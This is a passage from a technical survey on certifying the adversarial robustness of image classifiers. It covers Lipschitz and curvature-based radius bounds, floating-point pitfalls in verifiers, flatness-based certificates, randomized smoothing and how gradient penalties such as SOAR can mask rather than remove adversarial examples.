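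Unlike CLEVER's sampling, bounds over a whole region give safe radii for the single-ReLU margin on which CLEVER almost always returns 5. That margin starts at 0.5, stays flat for a distance of 0.5 and then falls with a slope of 10, so it reaches zero at a distance of 0.55. The product of layer norms is 10, which certifies a radius of 0.5/10 = 0.05. The interval method certifies 0.5 because it can prove that the ReLU stays off up to that distance. Both radii are below the true distance, though the first is 11 times too small.

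Saturated units don't invalidate the layer-norm product as a bound, because a ReLU with an upper limit has a factor of 1, like an ordinary ReLU, no matter how many units are at their limit for a particular image. The interval method counts a saturated unit's slope as zero only if the unit provably stays saturated throughout the ball.

Goodfellow's ramps make the certificate weaker. Putting the slope-5 ramps from his illustration in front of the small network raises the product of layer norms from 4 to 20 and cuts the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.02, while the true distance hardly changes. Ramps narrow enough for CLEVER to miss on CIFAR-10 would have slopes above 10¹¹, and the certified radius would be practically zero.

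With a true jump there is no finite constant at all, since, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note, every Lipschitz function is continuous. Giving a rounding layer a factor of 1 would be unsafe, just as CLEVER's surrogate gradient was, but it is possible to treat the rounding separately. Rounding two pixel values to steps of 1/255 can increase the difference between them by at most 1/255. If γ is the margin and L is a bound for the network behind the rounding, the radius

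γ/L − 1/255

is valid for the complete classifier. With the product of layer norms, and assuming the margin is still 0.4, the small network's radius falls only from 0.1 to 0.096. So masking by a known rounding step needn't ruin a certificate, provided the evaluator accounts for the jump instead of differentiating through it.

### How much the bounds lose

Huster and colleagues show that the product of layer norms cannot tightly bound the slope of some functions. For example, |x| has a slope of at most 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of that network's ℓ∞ layer norms is 2.

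No ReLU network can compute |x| with a product of layer norms below 2. For any ReLU network, the sizes of all the changes in slope along a line, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most twice the product of the layer norms. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and the end slopes add another 2, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2. The more times a function goes up and down, the larger the product it needs, even if it is never steep.

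The bound behind the semidefinite program is exact for |x| because it is computed from both layers together. But it can be loose, because it may add the slopes of two hidden units that are never on at the same time. Huster and colleagues give an example where this doubles the bound.

These limits come from the methods, since classifiers with much better certificates exist in principle. Huster and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class and found that it was at least 0.392 for 95% of them. They prove that some Lipschitz function classifies all of those images correctly with a certified radius of half that distance, about 50 grey levels. This function would probably do badly on new images, since it essentially memorises those it was built from. But the certificates achieved in practice at the time were far smaller even on the training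 images, which they took as evidence that the networks couldn't represent good certifiable functions. This seems right to me for ReLU networks with penalised layer norms, and later work has largely acted on it.

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, found a different source of looseness, which remains even if the evaluator knows the Lipschitz constant exactly. For example, the margin max(x₁, x₂) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. At the point (a, a), with a positive, the margin is a, so the certified radius is a. To change the prediction, however, an attacker must lower both inputs to zero, a distance of √2·a. With d inputs, the true distance is √d·a, while the certified radius is still a.

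The cause is geometric. Points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a corner form a curve, but the margin of a piecewise-linear network is constant along straight segments. Leino proves that dividing by the Lipschitz constant can't recover every robust point for such networks, although it could if the network were free to compute curved functions. More units can approximate the curve. In a two-dimensional test, two hidden units were enough for a perfect decision boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. (For an ℓ∞ attacker this example loses nothing, because both the certified radius and the true distance are a.)

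### Networks trained for their certificates

The usual response to these limits is to choose a network for which the easily computed bound is nearly exact. For an ℓ2 attacker, a layer's factor is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Both layers of the small network have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, which is also the exact ℓ2 slope. The two match because the first layer stretches every direction equally.

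Designers get the same effect in large networks with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a factor of 1. They also replace ReLUs with MinMax units, which sort pairs of numbers instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting the pair (x, −x) and keeping the larger number gives |x| with a product of 1, which no ReLU network can achieve. MinMax networks are still piecewise linear, so Leino's objection applies to them.

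If the whole network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is the gap between the top two logits divided by √2. Computing it takes a single forward pass, but training has to make the gaps large. Training matters just as much for the other bounds. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* compares two networks with the same architecture on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. For the network trained with the semidefinite bound, that bound proved an error of at most 35%. For the network trained with a linear-programming bound, the semidefinite bound proved an error of at most 93%, while the linear-programming bound proved at most 26%.

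Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, combined orthogonal layers with extra training images from a generative model. The resulting network both correctly classified and certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a measure called certified accuracy. GloRo, a 2021 method in their comparison, had reached 58.4%.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this type of network to between one and two billion parameters, whereas earlier designs stopped improving at much smaller sizes. It reports the best certified accuracy so far among deterministic Lipschitz methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and gains of up to 8% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

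The approach also works for labelling every pixel of a street scene. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certify images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels against ℓ2 attacks in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Their bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size, even one that no nearby image would cause.

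For ℓ∞ attacks, Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, start with an adversarially trained network and substitute linear functions for some of the ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the verifier no longer has to allow for both states. They measured certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images with a verifier that bounds the logits directly rather than dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant.

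| CIFAR-10 network | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | ℓ2, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Orthogonal layers and generated images (2023) | ℓ2, 36/255 | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| The same network | ℓ2, 108/255 | 87.0% | 53.5% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Linearity grafting (2025) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 71.1% | 52.0% |
| Certified training (CTBench) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 71.0% | 58.3% |
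| Linearity grafting (2025) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 49.8% | 21.4% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows aren't comparable, since neither kind of ball contains the other. Within the ℓ∞ rows, grafting reduced the local Lipschitz constant from 65.95 to 16.63, raised certified accuracy by 15 points and lowered clean accuracy by nine. Certified training, which optimises a proven bound directly, did better but took almost five times as long as the basic version of grafting.

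Replacing a ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 can raise the local Lipschitz constant, although Han and Kim state that it never does. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1. Replacing the second ReLU with half its input gives ReLU(x) + x/2, which has slope 1.5 for positive x. Their claim does hold for bounds that let every ReLU switch independently, provided the network has one hidden layer and the replacement slopes are between 0 and 1.

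A sound method can be weak on a network that was not trained for it. After adversarial training alone, 74.1% of test images withstood a strong PGD attack on their largest network, which has 17 million parameters, but the verifier could certify only 0.2%. With grafting and an extra training penalty, 55.8% withstood the attack and 51.4% were certified. The original network was not necessarily fragile, since the verifier had a limit of 300 seconds per image and may have run out of time.

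### Proofs about real numbers and code in floating point

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Suppose a network adds 8,388,608 (2²³) to a pixel value x, applies a ReLU and then subtracts 8,388,608. A final layer subtracts the result from 0.6 to give the margin. In exact arithmetic the margin is 0.6 − x, every layer has a factor of 1, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

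At that size, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1 apart, so the addition rounds x to a whole number. If x is 0.45, the program computes a margin of 0.6 and certifies a radius of 0.6. Raising x by only 0.06, to 0.51, makes it round to 1, and the margin becomes −0.4. The certified radius is therefore ten times too large, even though the proof contains no mistake. The program computes a step function that isn't in the mathematical description of the network. Automatic differentiation wouldn't reveal the steps, since it returns a slope of −1, as the formula predicts.

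Researchers have exploited such errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found adversarial examples for inputs on which a complete verifier had declared a trained network robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used weights of very different sizes to hide a backdoor from a verifier based on integer programming. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples within the certified radii of neural networks and even of linear classifiers, whose radii are exact in real arithmetic.

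A certificate can allow for rounding. If the computed margin is never more than e away from the exact one within the region, the radius

(computed margin − 2e)/L

is safe, provided the evaluator also rounds L up and the final result down. One e covers the error at the original image and the other covers the error at the perturbed one. In the example e is 0.5, so the numerator is negative and the program should certify nothing. In an ordinary network the rounding errors are usually far smaller than the margin, so the allowance should cost little, but somebody has to prove a value for e.

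The Lipschitz constant can also be slightly wrong. *LipNeXt* keeps its matrices orthogonal during training with a shortened series for the matrix exponential, which introduces small errors. In the shortest version, one update can stretch a vector by up to about two parts in ten million, or 0.02% after a thousand updates in the worst case. *LipNeXt* corrects this at the end of each epoch by resetting every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Other methods estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix to find the direction it stretches most. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is too low and the radius too large, as with CLEVER. A strict certificate needs a proven upper bound on the norms of the stored weights, even when the network is designed to keep them all at 1.

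## Is the gradient at a single point enough when curvature is bounded?

The gradient at the image is enough to certify a radius if the evaluator can also prove a limit on how fast the gradient changes nearby. This limit, the curvature bound, replaces the search for the steepest slope in the ball. It must still hold throughout a region, and it exists only for networks without jumps or kinks. If the evaluator leaves out part of the gradient, the certified radius can be too large even when the curvature bound is correct.

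### From a Taylor bound to a radius

Suppose the gradient of the margin changes by at most M per unit of distance:

‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖_q ≤ M‖δ‖_p.

Let γ be the margin at the image, b the dual norm of its gradient there, and r the length of the perturbation. After a fraction t of the straight line from x to x + δ, the gradient norm is at most b + Mtr, so the margin is falling at a rate of at most (b + Mtr)r. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

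g(x + δ) ≥ γ − br − Mr²/2.

The right-hand side reaches zero at

r = (−b + √(b² + 2Mγ))/M.

Weng and colleagues used this formula for their second-order score, but they estimated the curvature by sampling. If M is a proven bound, the formula gives a certified radius, again capped at R if M holds only within a ball of radius R.

In the three-pixel example, the margin is 1 and the gradient is (2, −1, 2), with an ℓ2 norm of 3. Dividing the margin by the norm gives 0.333. If M = 4, the certified radius is (−3 + √17)/4, or about 0.281. This is exact for the margin

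1 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃ − 2‖δ‖₂²,

because moving directly against the gradient by slightly more than 0.281 changes the prediction.

### Dropped coordinates and flat spots

If the evaluator drops the first coordinate, b falls from 3 to √5 and the claimed radius rises to 0.342. The perturbation of length 0.281 still changes the prediction, so the claim is false. M is correct in both calculations, but it limits only how much the gradient changes, not how large it is at the original input.

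Dropping all three coordinates of the gradient gives √(2γ/M), or 0.707. This is too large but finite, whereas dividing the margin by a gradient norm of zero gives infinity. The curvature bound limits the error less when the classifier is nearly linear. With M = 0.01 and the same gradient, the true distance would be about 0.33, but the formula without the gradient would give 14.

This bound is easier to repair than the one based on the steepest slope. M already accounts for any change in the gradient, so the evaluator needs to know the size of the dropped entries only at the image.

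A gradient that really is close to zero causes no error in the curvature certificate. The earlier margin, 0.5 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1), is flat at x = 0 and reaches zero at x = 0.15. Its ReLU can be approximated smoothly by a softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, whose slope changes by at most β/4 per unit. With β = 100, the bound M on the smoothed margin's curvature is 250, and the gradient at x = 0 is about 0.0005. Dividing the margin by this gradient gives a radius of about 1,100, while the curvature certificate gives 0.063.

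As β grows, the bend gets sharper and the certified radius shrinks towards zero. A ReLU has no finite curvature bound M, because its gradient jumps at the kink. Software that differentiates a ReLU network twice still returns zero curvature almost everywhere. An evaluator who used that zero as M would again be dividing the margin by the gradient norm at one point.

### Calculating M from the weights

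Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to prove a curvature bound for ℓ2 attacks on networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and softplus. With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, called the Hessian, is

W₁ᵀ diag(v ⊙ σ″(z)) W₁,

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights, v is the difference between the two classes' output weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ″(z) lists the activations' second derivatives. Only σ″(z) depends on the image, and each of its entries has a known range. Taking the worst value for every hidden unit gives two fixed matrices whose extreme eigenvalues bound the curvature at every input. A positive margin is in danger only from downward curvature, so the most negative eigenvalue, m, is the one that matters.

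The two-input network from the previous section can serve as an example if softplus units s, with β = 1, replace its ReLUs:

g(x) = s(x₁ + x₂) − s(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2.

The second derivative of s is at most 1/4 and each row of W₁ has squared length 2, so the curvature lies between −0.5 and 0.5. At (0.5, 0.3) the margin is 0.173 and the gradient norm is 1.248. With the curvature bound M = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.135, and the true distance to the decision boundary is about 0.139. Using only the Lipschitz constant, which is 2, gives a certified radius of 0.086.

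Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build the bound one layer at a time. If a network applies g and then f, and L and M denote each function's Lipschitz constant and curvature bound, the ℓ2 version of their rule is

M_total ≤ L_f·M_g + M_f·L_g².

The first term comes from the curvature of g, which f can magnify. The second comes from the curvature of f and grows with the square of how much g stretches the input. In the small network, the first layer has L = √2 and no curvature, so the softplus layer brings the bound to 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The output layer multiplies this by √2, giving 0.71. This is looser than 0.5, but it only reduces the radius from 0.135 to 0.134.

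The method covers any ℓp norm and networks with many layers, including residual ones. The activation must be differentiable and never decreasing, with bounds on its slope and on how fast its slope changes. The method also tightens the bounds by fixing one of the two points in the definition of a Lipschitz constant at the image being certified. For tanh at an input of 2, this reduces the constant from 1 to less than 0.582.

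### A search for the nearest adversarial example

Singla and Feizi use the curvature bound in an optimisation problem instead of a closed formula. They want the point nearest to the image x₀ where the margin is zero, which is hard to find directly. They therefore minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηg(x)

over all x, for a chosen weight η. At any point on the decision boundary the second term is zero, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. If η is positive and at most 1/|m|, the upward bend of the first term is at least as strong as any downward bend of the second. The problem is then convex, and standard methods can find its global minimum. The best η gives the largest lower bound.

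With the same m and exact optimisation, this lower bound is never worse than the one from the Taylor formula, because it uses the network's actual shape rather than a worst-case parabola. If the minimising point lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the nearest adversarial example. This happened in 44%, 23% and 20% of cases for MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, respectively.

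Singla and Feizi report the distance from the image to the minimising point as their certificate. If the gradient at the image is exactly zero, the minimising point can be the image itself, which gives a radius of zero. The Taylor formula would still give a certified radius of √(2γ/|m|).

### When curvature certifies more than a Lipschitz bound

Entesari and colleagues prove a condition under which the curvature certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate γ/L. For two classes it simplifies to

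M ≤ 2L(L − b)/γ.

The curvature certificate therefore works best when the margin is small and the gradient at the image is much smaller than the Lipschitz constant. In the two-input softplus network, the limit on M is about 17, far above 0.5. In the softplus version of the flat margin, the limit is 400, so the curvature certificate is better until the bend sharpens past about β = 160.

The same information can prove that an adversarial example exists. Moving a distance r directly against the gradient lowers the margin by at least br − Mr²/2. If b² is larger than 2Mγ, the prediction must change just beyond

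(b − √(b² − 2Mγ))/M.

For the two-input network this is 0.143, so the true distance lies between 0.135 and 0.143. Entesari and colleagues call this upper bound an attack certificate. It isn't available at a flat spot, where b is close to zero, but the lower bound still holds there.

Large curvature bounds are the main practical obstacle. Singla and Feizi warn that ordinary training, especially of deep networks, can produce bounds so large that the certificates are very small, so they penalised the bound during training. Their networks with two, three and four layers reached certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% on MNIST, compared with about 45% for the interval-based training methods they tested. Accuracy fell with depth, which suggests that the bounds loosen with each added layer, as products of layer norms do.

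### A certificate based on flat minima

Walter, Adilova and colleagues derived a radius from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026). Researchers had long suspected that a network is more robust if its training loss is at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

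Their argument divides the network into a feature extractor φ and a last linear layer with weights w. Perturbing the image changes the features. Because the last layer is linear, some change in its weights would have had the same effect on the logits, so a limit on how the loss responds to the weights also limits how it responds to the image. If Δ is the size of the change in the features relative to their original length, the Taylor bound is

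loss increase ≤ Δ‖w‖·‖∇_w ℓ‖ + Δ²κ/2 + a cubic remainder.

Here ∇_w ℓ is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to w. The curvature term κ, which they call relative sharpness, is

κ = ‖w‖²·‖φ(x)‖²·Σ p_j(1 − p_j),

where p_j is the predicted probability of class j. They then assume that training has reached a minimum, omit the gradient term, and solve the remaining inequality for the radius.

Opazo (2026) objects in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that training sets only the average gradient to zero, while the certificate needs a zero gradient for each example. In his counterexample, three training examples all have the input 1, but two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients of the two examples with label 1 then cancel the gradient of the third, but none of the three gradients is zero.

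Lowering the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows. With a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.0299, which includes this perturbation of 0.01. The counterexample therefore refutes the guarantee about the loss, but it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense because the prediction doesn't change. Restoring the gradient term raises the bound to 0.0033, which is valid here.

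High confidence alone doesn't justify omitting the gradient term. A well-trained network fits almost every example, so the individual gradients are nearly zero, but the curvature term shrinks just as fast. With two classes, both terms are proportional to 1 − p as the probability p of the correct class approaches 1.

Restoring the gradient term doesn't fix a separate error in the published remainder. The weight change in the Taylor expansion has size Δ‖w‖, so the remainder should grow with ‖w‖³, but the published version omits this factor. Suppose the only possible inputs are 1 and −1, the feature is the input itself, and the last-layer weights are 0 for class 0 and 15 for class 1. Changing the input from 1 to −1 flips the prediction and raises the loss for class 1 by 15. Even with the gradient term included, the bound allows an increase of only 0.67, which is too small for the prediction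 to change.

Walter and colleagues had said they didn't intend the bound as a practically tight guarantee. This would explain a radius that is too small, but in these examples the radius is too large.

Experiments by Walter and colleagues also show why low sharpness is a poor sign of robustness. They multiplied the last layer's weights by 100. Ignoring bias terms, this makes a network more confident without changing its predictions. Sharpness fell, and the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under PGD rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on clean images. But all the adversarial examples computed before the scaling still worked, and they recognise this as gradient masking. They also found that PGD usually passes through a sharp region at the decision boundary and ends in a very flat one, where the network confidently predicts the wrong class.

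### The missing term in trained networks

Opazo measured the omitted term in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using the same 2,048 test images for each. He moved the last layer's input features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The table covers all 10,240 network-image pairs, and the ratios are medians.

| Change relative to feature length | Loss increase exceeds the curvature term | Gradient term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual increase |
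|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The gradient term clearly matters in trained networks. But the table's comparison leaves out the cubic remainder, which contains the sixth power of the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant and could be huge. So although the small counterexample refutes the complete published bound, the table doesn't show that the bound fails on these ResNets.

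Opazo's repair is the gradient-plus-curvature certificate again, applied to the loss as a function of the features h. For any change d in the features,

loss increase ≤ ‖∇_h ℓ‖·‖d‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The curvature in any direction equals the variance of the classes' weights in that direction, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. A variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range, so M = D²/4 is valid everywhere, whether or not training has reached a minimum. In the three-example counterexample, the certified radius for a loss tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.0299 to 0.00043, which is almost exactly the true distance.

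The repair also makes the result unaffected by adding the same vector to every class's weights. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make κ arbitrarily large, while D depends only on differences between classes and so stays the same. To turn the result into a radius for images, however, an evaluator has to divide by a proven upper bound on the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant, and that bound can be very loose for a deep network.

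### Zero gradients in smoothed classifiers

Randomized smoothing provides a curvature-like bound without analyzing the network's weights. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network predicts the most common class for a share p of all possible noisy copies of an input, the standard certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This radius is based on the worst case, a flat decision boundary with all the wrong predictions on one side. For a given p, that case also has the largest possible gradient of p, so a smaller gradient rules it out and allows a larger radius.

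*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* calculates the largest radius that p and its gradient can justify. The gradient is zero in the "sandwich" mentioned earlier, which has one wrong region on each side of the image. Each region contains half of the wrong predictions, so the radius is close to the standard one for a classifier with half as many errors. In an image with thousands of pixels, the wrong predictions would be much farther away if a zero gradient forced them to spread out in every direction. The table gives the radii that follow from the theorem.

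| Share p | Standard radius | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

The gain is never more than about 0.46σ, and no cleverer proof could increase it without further information about the classifier.

In practice the gain is smaller, because an evaluator has to estimate the gradient norm from noisy copies and allow for error. Averaging the network's own gradients can fail as CLEVER does, because the samples may all miss a narrow, steep region. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* instead multiplies each noise vector by the network's output. This doesn't require differentiating the network, so it works even if the gradients are masked, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. One experiment used 100 million samples for images of only 7 × 7 pixels.

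### Stable gradients as proof of fragility

A gradient that changes slowly makes an attack easier if it is also large. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use this to prove that convolutional networks with random weights nearly always have adversarial examples close to a given input. The proof has three steps, each of which holds with high probability:

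- The network's output, whose sign determines the class, has size at most a.
- The gradient norm at the input is at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Throughout that ball, the slope in the direction of the original gradient is then at least 2C/3. Moving 2a/C along that direction changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The attack certificate uses the same reasoning, but with a curvature bound calculated for one particular network instead of the properties of random weights. The third step works because, as the input dimension grows, the gradient spreads over so many coordinates that its largest entry becomes very small.

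A single gradient step finds such an adversarial example with probability at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, the example's ℓ2 distance from the input is on the order of the input's ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of its dimension. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of about that size. Earlier work showed that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, but only at a greater distance and without a way to find them.

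The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and smooth activations. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs. "Most" in the title refers to random weights, so the result doesn't cover trained networks. It does show that gradient masking isn't normal for this architecture before training, because one gradient is usually enough to find an adversarial example in an untrained network.

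## Does training for small or sparse gradients remove adversarial examples or hide them?

Training for small or sparse gradients can either remove adversarial examples or hide them. It removes them when it limits how far the margin can fall anywhere within the attacker's reach. If it only shrinks the loss gradient at the training images, it may make the network extremely confident without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient at an image can be small in both cases, so researchers have to test these networks with attacks that don't rely on that gradient.

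### Penalising the gradient

Input-gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss ℓ for every image:

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q².

The gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the penalty uses the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the squared norm from an attacker who may use any perturbation v but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ) for it. If the loss has curvature of at most C, the attacker's gain minus this cost is at most

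δ/(2(1 − δC)) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q²,

which is the penalty with λ = δ/(1 − δC). The derivation needs δC < 1. If the loss can bend more sharply than that, the attacker's gain may outgrow the cost, and the gradient at the image no longer limits it.

Calculating the penalty exactly during training means differentiating twice, which is slow for large networks. Finlay and Oberman instead move the image a distance h = 0.01 in a direction based on the gradient, divide the change in loss by h, and penalise the square of the result. They argue that this also discourages bends in the loss, since a bend between the two points adds to the change. But in the ℓ∞ version, each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by only 0.01/√3072, less than a twentieth of a grey level, while attacks can usually move it by up to eight grey levels. A steep change in the loss one grey level away would not affect the penalty. If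 the gradient is exactly zero, the method doesn't move the image and the penalty is zero.

### A lower bound that allows for bending

Finlay and Oberman also prove a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. In terms of the margin g, which here means the smallest margin over all rival classes, no perturbation shorter than ε changes the prediction if

g(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε·‖∇g(x)‖_q.

The correction ω(ε) is the most that the margin can fall below its linear approximation when any input moves by up to ε. If the curvature is at most M, then ω(ε) is at most Mε²/2, which gives the certificate from the previous section. Unlike M, ω(ε) can be finite for a ReLU network.

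The earlier margin 0.5 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1) shows how the correction works. At the kink, x = 0.1, the linear approximation can be flat while the margin falls by 10ε, so ω(ε) = 10ε. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, so the condition becomes 0.5 − 10ε ≥ 0, which certifies a distance of 0.05, while the true distance is 0.15. The bound is safe but loose because ω is set by the worst input anywhere, which here is at the kink.

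The proof requires an upper bound on ω. In their experiments, Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and extreme value theory, as CLEVER does for the Lipschitz constant, and they call the resulting figures heuristic. The table compares the estimated upper bounds on the error rate with the errors that four attacks found on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Two of the attacks, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier, were chosen partly because they work on masked networks.

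| Training | Clean error | Estimated ceiling, 2/255 | Error found, 2/255 | Estimated ceiling, 8/255 | Error found, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 100% | 70.8% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 100% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 26.6% | 22.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 19.4% | 24.9% | 100% | 70.4% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 20.7% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 58.7% |

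The attacks found more errors than the ceiling allows in three places, so some of the claimed radii were too large. Using only the gradient norm at each image, without ω, would have made every radius at least as large and overstated robustness even more.

The penalty seems to remove some adversarial examples. With λ = 1, about 41% of images survived all four attacks at 8/255, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, did better at 54% but took 12 hours instead of five. Later attacks support this conclusion for a similar penalty. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network with an unsquared ℓ1 penalty evaluated at slightly perturbed images. Its accuracy was 32.3% under 20 steps of PGD and 27.6% under the strongest attack they tried, so although the defence was weak, PGD had not greatly overstated its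 robustness.

### Making the loss gradient vanish

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, and a network can have a small loss gradient without being robust. For example, a two-class linear classifier might have a logit of 2 at some image and weights with an ℓ1 norm of 100. The image's ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is then 0.02, or about five grey levels. The ℓ1 norm of the cross-entropy gradient is the norm of the weights times 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is 11.9.

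Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the logit to 20 and the weight norm to 1,000, but leaves the distance to the decision boundary at 0.02. It also reduces 1 − p to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the norm of the loss gradient to about 0.000002. Training could therefore reduce the gradient norm by a factor of almost six million, and the squared penalty by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³, without moving the boundary. The bound with ω would still hold, because a valid ω has to include the loss's rise from almost 0 to 0.69, its value at the boundary, within a distance of 0.02.

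This scaling doesn't affect the radius calculated from the logit and its gradient, since both grow tenfold.

### SOAR

SOAR, short for second-order adversarial regularisation, is the clearest example of this failure in a real network. Ma and colleagues wanted a penalty that would mimic adversarial training more closely than the gradient norm alone. They approximated the loss near an image by a second-order Taylor expansion,

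ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²ℓ(x)δ,

and penalised an estimate of how high this approximation could rise within the attacker's budget.

The result is a training penalty, not a certificate, because nothing limits the error of the expansion. The stated upper bound on the expansion is also wrong, because its derivation equates the average length of a random vector with its root-mean-square length. If the gradient and curvature are both zero and the budget is very small, the bound is about 0.1 below the loss at the unperturbed image.

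For a linear classifier with a sigmoid output, the gradient term in the penalty is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature term to p(1 − p). Both vanish when the classifier is confident and correct, so the penalty stops restraining the weights. Ma and colleagues saw this in early experiments and tried evaluating the penalty at three starting points, namely the image itself, a random point nearby, and the result of a one-step attack with half the budget. They trained ResNet-10s without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and tested them against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The white-box attacks used the network's own gradients, and the transfer attacks used perturbations computed on a separate, ordinarily trained ResNet-10.

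| Where SOAR evaluates the penalty | Mean confidence | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 99.99% | 91.7% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| A random nearby point | 99.98% | 91.7% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| A one-step adversarial example | 97.71% | 88.0% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

With the first starting point, robust accuracy is at most 2.86%, because the transferred perturbations stay within the same budget. White-box PGD overstated it by 86 percentage points.

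On average, 1,043 of the 3,072 entries in this network's loss gradient were non-zero, compared with all 3,072 after adversarial training. A saturated softmax sets every entry for an image to zero, as it did in the ballot network. About two thirds of the images therefore probably had a gradient of zero, rather than every image having about a thousand non-zero entries. A radius with the loss gradient's norm in the denominator would be infinite for those images, so it would overstate their robustness.

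Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They raised the perturbation budget to 1, enough to turn any image into any other, and found that the masked network still classified 9.7% of images correctly. But PGD's 20 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 40/255, so most of the change must have come from its random starting point. The images were largely noise, and random guessing among ten classes would give about the same accuracy.

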